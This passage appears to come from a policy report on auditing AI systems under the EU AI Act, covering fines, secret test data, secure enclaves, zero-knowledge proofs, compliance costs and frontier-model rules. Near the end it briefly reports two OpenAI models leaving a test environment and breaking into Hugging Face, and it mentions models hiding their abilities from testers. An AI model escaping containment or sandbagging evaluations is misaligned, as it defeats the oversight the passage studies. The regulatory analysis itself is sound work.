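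The authority can reduce this problem by choosing targets on evidence that developers don't control, such as complaints from rejected applicants. It could also look for ratios that cluster just above 0.80, as pollution readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit. Developers who cheat carefully will leave no such traces, so some inspections have to stay random. Grabowicz and colleagues want each sector to have its own rules on when external audits take place, which would let an authority for hiring software set its own mix of targeted and random inspections. The authority should announce the number of random visits in advance, because inspections deter cheating only if developers expect them.

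### Are the AI Act's fines large enough?

For a large company, the maximum fine for breaching a developer's duties is the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*. That is above even the €9.5 million needed under the targeted plan.

The maximum fine for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. It would exceed €9.5 million only for a company with a turnover above €950 million. This fine applies only to information supplied "in reply to a request", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. If the hiring firm put a false ratio in a register unasked, the authority would probably have to treat this as a breach of the firm's general duties. The maximum is higher for developers of general-purpose models, whom the Commission can fine up to €15 million or 3% of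 turnover for misleading information, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

Small firms are harder to deter, because their maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million can be fined at most €150,000 for breaching its duties. With a 2% chance of inspection, its expected loss is €3,000, far less than the €50,000 it saves by cheating. The authority would have to inspect a third of all such firms every year to remove the profit. The maximum fine for misleading information is €50,000, so the start-up would profit from cheating unless the authority caught it every time.

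These calculations leave out some of what a cheating developer can lose. An authority can order a product off the market, which could ruin a start-up that sells nothing else. Grabowicz and colleagues expect the risk of exposure, and its effect on the share price, to discourage manipulation, and they cite Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests as a parallel. The example fits their argument poorly, because Volkswagen cheated for years despite having a very valuable reputation. The calculations also assume that inspectors catch every fraud and that authorities impose the maximum fine. If inspectors miss half the frauds, every break-even figure in the table doubles.

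Increasing the chance of detection is more promising than raising the fines, because a fine that bankrupts a start-up for one false figure is hard to defend in court. An automated check that covered all 10,000 products and caught only half the cheats would lower the break-even fine to €100,000.

### Public and secret test data

Grabowicz and colleagues would divide the agency's test data into two similar halves. The agency would publish one half for developers to use in their own audits. It would keep the other half on machines with no outside connection and use it only in external audits. The split addresses the risk that developers train their software on the test. Grabowicz and colleagues cite GPT-4, which OpenAI reported as passing many college-level tests and solving coding problems, but which later did worse on tests from outside its training data.

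When the agency inspects a product, it can compare three figures. For the hiring software they might look like this:

| Filed by the firm, public CVs | Measured by the agency, public CVs | Measured by the agency, secret CVs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | No sign of cheating |
| 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.81 | The firm made a mistake or invented the figure |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 | The firm trained its software on the public CVs or adjusted it to suit them |

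A false filing is the easier of the two problems to detect, because even a small mismatch on the public half needs an explanation. Comparing the halves is a much less sensitive test. With 6,000 CVs in each, chance alone can make an honest firm's two ratios differ by about 15%, so a firm that raised its ratio from 0.82 to 0.90 on the public half would probably go undetected.

The secret half also has to stay secret after the agency uses it. Grabowicz and colleagues assume that developers may be hostile, and would not let any system communicate with the outside world once it has seen this data. The firm would therefore have to give the agency a copy of its model and never get that copy back. Only an inspection justifies this much trouble, so the agency can't use the secret half to check all 10,000 products.

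### Letting the agency's server ask the questions

An automated audit can cover far more products because the model stays with its developer and answers questions from the agency's server. The proposal is inconsistent about which questions to use. Its main text proposes withholding the test data from developers, an approach taken from SAIL-ON, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, but an appendix proposes using the public half of the data for automated audits.

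Public data is good enough to catch invented figures. Suppose the firm has to file its software's decision on each of the 6,000 public CVs, along with the cut-off score, and not just the ratio. To report a ratio of 0.92 instead of 0.82, it would have to falsify about 70 decisions, adding 35 women to the shortlist and removing 35 men. The agency's server then sends 300 randomly chosen CVs to the firm's model and compares the answers with the filed decisions. Each false decision has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁷⁰, or about 97%. A server could run this check for every product in the register.

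But a firm that had trained its software on the public CVs would pass this check easily. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can score over 99% on test data its developer has seen in advance and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. To catch this, the agency's server has to send CVs the developer has not seen. It can use each batch only once, because the firm's computers will have a copy by the end of the session. The agency therefore needs a steady supply of new CVs, which is a good reason to reserve this check for a random sample of products.

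### Is the tested model the one on sale?

The hiring firm could connect a well-behaved model to the agency's server and sell employers a different one. Volkswagen did something similar with cars that cut their emissions only under test conditions.

The simplest check is for the agency to buy the software under another name and submit the CVs from the audit through an ordinary customer's account. The firm can't treat the agency differently if it can't tell which customer is the agency. If the software always gives the same CV the same score, the results should match the audit exactly. This check works less well when the firm adapts its software for each employer, or when the software uses a language model whose answers vary from one run to the next.

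Researchers have studied the second case because companies that sell access to language models have a motive to cheat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a seller that advertises a large model but answers some or all requests with a smaller, cheaper one. The buyer sees only text, so the auditor has to judge from that text whether it came from the advertised model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test in which the auditor sends 200 requests, then uses its own copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. Honest sellers run the same model with different settings, which tends to make all the answers a little more or less surprising. The test adjusts for this shift and counts the answers that still look unusual. The requests for one test cost less than $0.16.

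When sellers secretly used another model for one request in ten, the test caught them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 simulated settings, and usually almost always. But when the substitute was an earlier version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, the test never caught a substitution of 10% of requests and caught one of 25% only 7% of the time. A firm that secretly kept selling last year's version could therefore escape detection, and this is probably more tempting than switching to a competitor's model.

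False alarms also matter when an authority tests thousands of products. The test wrongly flagged honest sellers up to 6.9% of the time, depending on the seller. At that highest rate, 10,000 honest developers would set off 690 false alarms, so the authority should repeat a failed test before accusing anyone.

Another obstacle is that the auditor needs the model itself. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which describes an earlier method, also assumes that the auditor has a faithful copy, and it covers only models that anyone can download. Most makers of hiring software don't publish their models. The agency could require each firm to deposit a copy of the audited version, but it would then have to guard thousands of trade secrets.

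*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which the auditor checks the computation instead of the answers. The seller first commits to a record of the steps its computers carried out, and the auditor then picks a few at random to verify. This applies random inspection to the steps of a calculation rather than to firms. The method needs much more cooperation from the seller than a test purchase does.

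### Running the audit in secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software is running inside. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses these features to let a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other run a test together.

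For the hiring software, the agency and the auditor would first agree on the test program and the CVs. The enclave starts and proves with an attestation that it is running the published software. The firm then uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. Neither can see what the other has sent. The enclave runs the test and releases only the final result.

It also calculates a hash of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the model's file. A signed record links this hash to the test and the result, and goes into a public log. When employers use the software, it runs in an enclave that compares the model's hash with the one in the log and does not start if they differ. An applicant could receive a signed statement that the audited version had processed her CV.

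Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, and ran 500 questions from each of three standard tests. The prototype worked, but it was slow. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12. At those rates, an audit of 6,000 CVs with 1,000 tokens each would take 38 days and cost about $350, which any firm could afford.

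Newer hardware has largely removed this obstacle. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran much larger models on up to eight graphics processors with the secure mode on and off. The secure mode slowed the models by only 1% to 3% when they configured the software well, but by 30% to 40% with common default settings. Both work for Confidential.ai, whose name suggests an interest in the result, although they write that NVIDIA has independently reported similarly low figures.

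Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the enclave was secure. That assumption deserves more doubt, particularly when a developer audits itself. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to stop even an attacker with physical access to the machine, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that enclaves are not by design secure against physical attack. If the enclave is in the hiring firm's own server room, the firm is the most likely physical attacker. The agency should insist that the audit runs in a data centre the developer doesn't control. Everyone also has to trust the company that made the chip.

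### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private numbers that went into it. It relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. The hiring firm could prove that its model achieved a certain score on the agency's CVs, and the agency would learn nothing else about the model.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant recent design. The auditor first fixes the measure and the range of acceptable results. The developer then commits to its model by sending a code that matches only that model and reveals nothing about it. The auditor chooses the test data only after this, so the developer can no longer adjust the model to suit it. The developer runs the test and produces a proof, which the auditor can check in less than half a second. The measure can be a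 difference in performance between two groups of people, so the method could cover some kinds of fairness test.

Liang and colleagues report that a proof for one text of 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. If each of the 6,000 CVs needed one proof of this length, the proofs for the larger model would take about nine days on a single graphics processor, which would be tolerable for a yearly audit. However, Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, on synthetic numbers, and added up the times, and nobody has yet run a whole audit this way.

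Proofs are much less practical for everyday use, where the firm would have to show that each decision came from the audited model. *zkComposer* (2026), by Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, reports that a leading earlier method took 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token answer that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, generated in less than a tenth of a second. The paper's own method is up to 6.84 times faster, but even then the proof takes more than 200 times as long as the answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined sold such proofs, and judged that further research would be needed before they could be used for the largest models. The agency could combine the methods, using a proof or an enclave for the yearly audit and test purchases in between.

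An enclave or a proof can show that a specified model got the reported score on a specified test. It gives no information about disabled applicants if the agency's CVs include none, and it can't show how an employer's own settings change the ranking. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee that a model is safe or suitable.

The tested model may also differ slightly from the product. Both prototypes used models that had been compressed by storing their numbers less precisely. In the enclave, the compressed Llama answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version on a graphics processor. If the firm sells the full version, the agency has to test the full version.

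These methods also reveal little about how the firm trained its model. Proving how a model was trained takes far more computation. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, and training takes many thousands of steps. An inspector still has to read the firm's records and talk to its staff to find out whether managers' prejudices got into the training data.

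### Records, signatures and whistleblowers

Mökander and colleagues wanted stronger institutional safeguards for the AI Act's internal checks. Three such safeguards would make cheating riskier without many more inspectors.

One inspection can cover several years if developers keep good records. If they had to keep each audited version of the model for ten years, as the AI Act requires for their documentation, an inspector could repeat old tests as well as the latest one. With a 2% chance of inspection each year, the chance of discovering a false figure within ten years would then be about 18%, and the break-even fine would fall from €2.5 million to about €270,000.

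The firm should also record every test it runs, so that it can't quietly file only the best result. The agency could require the firm to register each test before running it, much as medical researchers register clinical trials.

Requiring a named person at the firm to sign each audit gives that person a personal reason to get the figures right. The EU's declaration of conformity already requires a signature, but the fines fall mainly on the company. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their accounts personally, with criminal penalties for knowingly false certificates. A similar rule for AI audits would matter most at the start-up that risks a fine of only €150,000. The signatory has to be senior enough to stop a launch, because otherwise the firm will have a junior engineer sign and take the blame.

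Employees are often the only people who know that a result is false. Suppose ten people at the hiring firm know that the filed ratio is invented, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it each year. The chance that at least one reports it is almost 10%, nearly five times the chance of a random inspection. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general protection for whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the Act. That should make it unlawful for the firm to sack an engineer for going to the authority, although her colleagues may still resent her. She is more likely to come forward if she can do it confidentially and if the firm's records support her account. Her report would give the authority a reason to inspect the firm that doesn't depend on the firm's own figures.

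## What does auditing many systems cost, and what does it miss?

A standard test of one AI product would probably cost its developer around €10,000. The management system that the EU AI Act also requires can cost a small firm more than ten times as much. A scheme that requires only the test is cheap because nobody examines how the developer built the product or what happens after the sale.

### The cost for one product

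The most detailed estimates date from 2021, when the Commission was drafting the Act. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the yearly cost of the planned requirements for an average product that took €170,000 to develop. They estimated how many minutes each task would take, valued that time at €32 an hour, and added the cost of purchases and extra staff.

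| Requirement | Estimated cost per product |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy, robustness and security testing | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

Renda and colleagues expected firms to do some of this work anyway and to get faster with practice, which would reduce the total by about 36%, to roughly €18,700.

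The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives a much lower figure of €6,000 to €7,000 per product in its cost table. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, warn readers to treat the two documents as separate sources, because the Commission left out some categories of cost. It left out human oversight, which mostly falls on the organisations that use a product, and accuracy and robustness testing, which it expected competent firms to do already. Leaving out testing matters here because a standardised audit would consist almost entirely of it.

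In a separate comparison with other regulated products, Renda and colleagues estimated that testing costs €10,000 on average, with a range of €100 to €1 million. Experts at their workshop thought testing AI would cost more, at least at first, because there were no common test procedures. If an agency supplied the CVs, the formula and the scoring software, the hiring firm would avoid much of that difficulty, but the agency would have to pay for the test data.

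### The management system costs more than the test

The largest cost is the quality management system, which the Act requires the firm to check first. Renda and colleagues estimate that a company with 100 employees and no such system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and bring one product to market, plus €71,400 a year afterwards. (Their cost table swaps two column headings, so the higher figures appear under companies that already have a system.) The estimates come largely from one expert on medical software at Philips, and six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop found them realistic.

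These figures assume a notified body audits the company. The hiring firm assesses itself, so it can subtract the auditors' fees. That leaves €124,900 to €224,900 at the start and €62,400 a year for an employee to maintain the system. The cost could easily be higher, because the study excludes legal advice and most of the experts thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists.

Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000, adding the highest setup cost to the first year's maintenance. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already have quality management systems, so counting their cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). Tech Monitor quoted a similar reply, which called such a bill a "truly exceptional case" because most of these companies already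 had to follow product safety law. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the study, also considered Mueller's figure too high.

Mueller's figure is too high for the hiring firm, if only because it includes fees the firm won't pay. But the replies fit makers of medical devices much better than makers of hiring software. Product safety law has never covered software that ranks CVs, and a start-up that makes it may well have no formal quality system.

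### One product or fifty

A company pays for its management system once, however many products it sells. The table uses the middle of each range for a firm that assesses itself, and a test cost of €10,000.

| | Firm with one product | Firm with fifty products |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the management system | €155,000 | €155,000 |
| Product documentation, at €20,000 each | €20,000 | €1,000,000 |
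| Testing, at €10,000 each | €10,000 | €500,000 |
| Total | €185,000 | €1,655,000 |
| Cost per product | €185,000 | €33,100 |

The small firm pays more for compliance than the €170,000 it spent developing an average product. The comparison understates the large firm's costs, because that firm probably has more staff and needs a more elaborate system. But even if its system cost five times as much, the large firm would pay only €45,500 per product.

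Some companies told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid regulated products. If start-ups stop selling hiring software, the register will list fewer products for employers to compare, and an applicant who sues will have fewer alternatives to point to.

Grabowicz and colleagues' proposed scheme would treat small firms better because it doesn't require a management system. The hiring firm would pay for its test and its entry in the register, and a company with fifty products would pay nearly fifty times as much. A €10,000 test would add about 6% to the cost of developing an average product. Grabowicz and colleagues want to protect small developers, including academics and open-source programmers, and warn that mandatory licensing would mainly exclude them.

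### Relief for small firms

The European Union acknowledged in its 2026 amendment that delays in standards and national preparations had made the burden "heavier than expected". Small firms can now submit technical documentation on a simplified form, and their quality management effort should be proportionate to their size. The relief extends to companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover, according to *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) by ACT, an industry group that had lobbied for this.

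When the changes were proposed, simpler documentation was expected to save €225 million a year, according to eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155B in savings*. If the form saved €10,000 per product, about 22,500 products a year would have to use it to save that much. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the savings estimates for the wider package as "overly simplistic and one-sided". Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

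The relief at least targets the biggest cost. The hiring firm's savings will depend on the Commission's guidelines, because even a simplified quality system has to provide the same level of protection. A simpler form also won't make the firm's ratio easier to compare with a competitor's.

### What a test of the finished product leaves out

Grabowicz and colleagues keep internal and automated audits cheap by limiting them to the deployment stage, so nobody has to interview engineers or read training records. At €1,550 a day, the rate Renda and colleagues used for auditing a quality management system, three auditors spending 40 working days each on one product would cost €186,000, about 20 times as much as the standard test.

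Output tests can reveal some problems that begin in the training data. Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and the tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as Reuters reported in 2018. Testing the tool on pairs of CVs that differed only in that word would have exposed the problem, though not its cause. But no output test could have revealed how Clearview AI collected its photographs of faces, a practice for which several European data protection authorities have fined the company.

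Bad design choices are harder to catch. Grabowicz and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who examined software that selected American patients for extra care. Its designers had used future healthcare spending as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software ranked Black patients too low. It would still have scored well on a test of how accurately it predicted spending. An agency would have found the problem only if its test data recorded how ill each patient was, and it would have collected that data only if it already doubted the designers' choice.

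An output test also can't show what people will do with the output. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to security footage. The police could have learned from a test that the software made mistakes, especially with Black faces, but not that officers would arrest a man on such weak evidence. Similarly, the hiring firm may sell its ranking as advice, but recruiters could treat it as a decision.

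Some systems cause harm only after they have been in use for a while. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in March 2016, because users had taught it to post racist messages. Testing before release would have examined Tay before users changed it. Hiring software usually changes more slowly, but an early mistake can reinforce itself for years if the developer retrains the model on the people its customers hired, and those customers hired the people the model ranked highest.

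### Testing again after every update

If the hiring firm releases an update every fortnight and pays €10,000 per test, it will spend €260,000 a year, more than it spent developing an average product. If it builds the test into its release process, the first run might still cost €10,000, but the other 25 might cost €200 each (an illustrative figure), for a total of €15,000. Frequent testing is therefore affordable only if it is almost entirely automated.

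Because the audit is cheap to repeat, an engineer can see the result on the same public CVs every fortnight and keep only the changes that improve the ratio. This can fit the product to the test even if the engineer doesn't mean to cheat. The firm should use its own data for routine checks and save the agency's CVs for major updates.

Deep audits go out of date too, and replacing one costs far more. If the firm retrains its model a month after a €186,000 audit, the auditors' findings about the old training data may no longer apply. Their findings about the company, such as who can stop a launch, will probably last longer. Respondents to the Commission's 2020 consultation also objected that requiring every result to be reproducible would force developers to keep every intermediate version of a product.

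### When the test becomes the whole job

A firm with a limited budget will first do the work the law requires. Suppose the hiring firm has 20 days for testing before a launch and used to spend them all on whatever worried its engineers. If the standard test and its paperwork take 15 days, the engineers have five left for problems the agency hasn't thought of, such as whether the software misreads the CVs of people who trained abroad.

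The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general form of this problem in 1991. When people have several tasks and only some are easy to measure, strong rewards for the measured tasks can draw effort away from the rest. A public ranking of shortlisting ratios would be such a reward.

The effect isn't inevitable. A firm that tested nothing before will test more than it did. The agency could also keep its own test short and later make the most useful of the developers' additional tests standard.

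### The same product in several countries

Grabowicz and colleagues argue that fragmented legislation can hinder innovation because companies have to adapt to rules that differ and keep changing. If ten authorities each required their own €10,000 test of the hiring software, the firm would pay €100,000, compared with €10,000 if all ten accepted one test. A start-up facing the higher bill might sell in fewer countries. The common catalogue of measures that Buckley and colleagues propose would help only if authorities accepted results from abroad.

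The EU has started to reduce duplication between its laws. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, so that manufacturers can skip the overlapping requirements. The hiring firm gains nothing from this because no such product law covers it. Organisations that must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights can now refer to their data protection assessment instead of repeating it.

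Some duplication is worth paying for. Testing the software on Canadian CVs might show that it undervalues French-language qualifications, which an American test set would probably miss. Repeating the paperwork for each country has no such benefit.

### Can AI do the auditing?

Software can already run a fixed test and calculate a ratio without a language model. Language models could take over some of the more expensive work, such as reading documentation, searching training data for suspicious patterns and inventing CVs that a product might handle badly. If they did it well, auditors could examine more than the finished system for much less than €186,000.

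The Compliance Cards program by Marino and colleagues is an early step in this direction. They wanted it to be fast enough to run whenever a developer retrains a model, and planned a tool that would use language models to fill in the cards from the developer's code and documents.

Language models can make serious mistakes in such documents. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a review of an Australian government system that penalises welfare claimants. Deloitte had used a language model for part of the work, and its report cited nonexistent academic papers and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic noticed the errors after the government published the report. Newer models may invent fewer references, but a few errors in a well-written review are hard to catch, especially if officials use a similar model to check it.

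A language model that makes mistakes could still help a regulator check audits, as long as people review the ones it flags. As an invented example, suppose 300 of 10,000 filed audits contain a serious error, and the model flags 90% of these and 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 755 audits, of which 270 would be faulty. Officials would have to read 755 files instead of 10,000, but they would be wrong to fine a firm because of a flag alone, since nearly two thirds of the flagged audits would contain no serious error.

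### A shallow audit of every system or a deep audit of a few

With €100 million, a country could test 10,000 products for €10,000 each, or investigate 500 of them for €200,000 each. Suppose a test finds 30% of the harm a product causes and an investigation finds 90%. The better choice then depends on how much of the total harm comes from the 500 products that would be investigated.

| How the harm is distributed | Found by testing all 10,000 | Found by investigating 500 |
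|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all products | 30% | 4.5% |
| 80% of it in 500 products that the regulator can identify | 30% | 72% |
| 80% of it in 500 products, but the regulator has to choose at random | 30% | 4.5% on average |
| Evenly, and the test detects only 2% of it | 2% | 4.5% |

Under these assumptions, deep audits do better when the 500 chosen products cause more than a third of all the harm, because 90% of one third is 30%. The regulator also has to identify those products. Size is a reasonable guide, since a product that ranks ten million applicants can do far more damage than one that ranks a thousand, and a developer can't easily hide its largest customers. Grabowicz and colleagues likewise suggest random external audits for high-risk systems used at large scale.

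Shallow audits do better than investigations when harm is spread across many small products and shows up in their outputs. Hiring software could be such a case if hundreds of firms sell similar tools and most of the harm is unequal shortlisting. If two or three products rank most of a country's applicants, the regulator should investigate those first. It should also favour investigations if the worst problems are in the training data or in recruiters' habits, because a shallow audit would miss them in every product.

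In practice a government can't move money so freely between tests and inspections, because developers pay for their own tests while the agency pays its inspectors. The government could charge developers a fee to fund inspections, ideally in proportion to the number of people their products affect, so that a start-up with one product doesn't pay as much as the market leader. Automation would make it easier to fund both. If it cut the cost of the standard test to €1,000, testing all 10,000 products would cost €10 million, and the remaining €90 million would pay for 450 investigations.

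## Does the approach suit general-purpose and frontier models?

Standardised internal audits only partly suit general-purpose models, which people can use for a wide range of tasks, and frontier models, which are the most capable of these. Such models have no single use on which to compare them. The hiring firm's product has one declared use, so an agency can write one test for it, but the language model inside the product may also draft contracts, answer medical questions and write malware.

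### Too many uses, and some of the wrong kind

An agency could list 1,000 uses of a general-purpose model and write a test for each. At €10,000 per test, the developer would pay €10 million per release, which a large AI company could afford. But the agency would have to collect 1,000 sets of test data and keep them up to date, and customers would soon find uses that weren't on the list.

The worst risks may also be too rare for an ordinary test to detect. Suppose the agency sends a model 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon and the model refuses them all. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If people made a million such requests, up to 3,000 could succeed. An error of 0.3 percentage points would hardly matter in a test of hiring software. Malicious users also look for wording that works and then share it, so a random sample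 of requests can make a model look safer than it is.

A model can also cause harm while its developer is still testing it or using it for research, so an audit that the developer has to file before a sale can come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

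### Testing task by task

Under the standardised scheme, developers would test these models task by task, following the same rules as for other software. In the 2026 version, Buckley and colleagues also treat general-purpose AI as a separate intended use with its own measures. A certificate might state that 99% of the scientific references a model gives are accurate. If someone used the model in medicine, the measures for medical software would apply as well.

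This works well for the hiring firm. It runs the agency's CVs through its finished product, and an employer can compare its results with those of competitors that use a different language model or none. The test also covers the firm's own instructions to the model, which the model's developer may never have seen.

The approach works less well when nobody declares the task. An employer can paste 200 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the best ten. The chatbot's developer has no shortlisting ratio to file because it has not offered the chatbot for hiring, and the employer has not bought any hiring software. The scheme would class this as an invalid use, but the agency would first have to find out about it. The agency could instead require developers of popular chatbots to run the tests for the most common consequential uses, even if they don't declare those uses.

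No developer will declare weapon-making as an intended use, so the special measures for general-purpose models would have to cover misuse. Buckley and colleagues leave the content of those measures to other researchers. Their scheme is also limited to commercial products, so it excludes models that a company uses only internally.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but no official European standard for this exists. As of October 2026, the European Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write one and was referring developers to a code of practice.

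The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in full on the Future of Life Institute's website, requires developers always to consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the developer defines tiers according to what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. The developer then decides what level of risk is acceptable and justifies its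 decision.

The developer also chooses the tests, though the code requires them to be rigorous. For example, testers should try as hard to get dangerous help from the model as a real attacker would, and should guard against a model that hides its abilities. They should also have enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. These rules about process are demanding, but they don't make results comparable between companies. One company could put a model in its top tier for cyberattacks when it can find an unknown software flaw, and another only when it can carry out a whole attack on its own.

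The developer reports all this to the Commission's AI Office in a Model Report. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. It includes all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and officials can ask for more. This is a good rule because it lets officials check whether the developer scored answers sensibly. But the full report doesn't have to be public. It is also due only when the model goes on the market, so a company that kept its best model for its own research could put off the report indefinitely.

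Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searches early for qualified evaluators and can't find any. A public call open for 20 working days can count as such a search. The second exception could become a loophole, since a developer that offers poor terms may well find nobody. If it finds nobody, though, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

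### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Office can evaluate a model even before release. In September a Commission spokesman said the Office could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These powers are much stronger than any that an authority has so far used against a maker of hiring software.

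According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. It has also opened a channel for complaints from companies that build on these models. The hiring firm could use this channel if its supplier's documentation were too thin for the firm to assess its own product.

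*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power.

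The EU has few people for this work. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, but Stan counted only 36 in the evaluation unit in July 2026. However, the drafters expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and even with 15, the unit would have more than two people for each. An authority responsible for thousands of hiring tools could never match that ratio, so the shortage of assessors is a much weaker argument for self-assessment at the frontier. The argument will become stronger if the EU leaves the threshold at 10²⁵ calculations, because hundreds of models could cross it within a few years, according to estimates the drafters cite.

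### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. In the report, they must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they may report that they used none.

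SB 53 goes further than the EU's code in one respect, because it requires companies to send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This applies even if they keep a model off the market.

The state can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework. That is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company with these duties. Penalising companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague ones, which are hard to break.

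New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

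| | Who chooses the tests? | Who sees the results? | Is an outside assessment compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, within rules on quality | AI Office | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | The public sees a summary; the state also gets summaries on internal use | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer | The public sees the framework | No |

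None of the three specifies what the tests must contain. China's standard for chatbots is more specific and sets pass marks and minimum sizes for question banks, but it mostly concerns what a chatbot says rather than what an attacker could do with it.

American legislators came close to requiring outside audits. California's SB 1047 would have required one every year from 2026, but the governor vetoed the whole bill in September 2024. A July 2025 version of SB 53 postponed the first audit to 2030, and legislators removed the requirement before they passed the bill that September. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required a yearly outside audit, but legislators removed it before the vote in June 2025. Both states kept the requirement that companies publish information, without requiring them to have it checked.

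### An audit function inside the company

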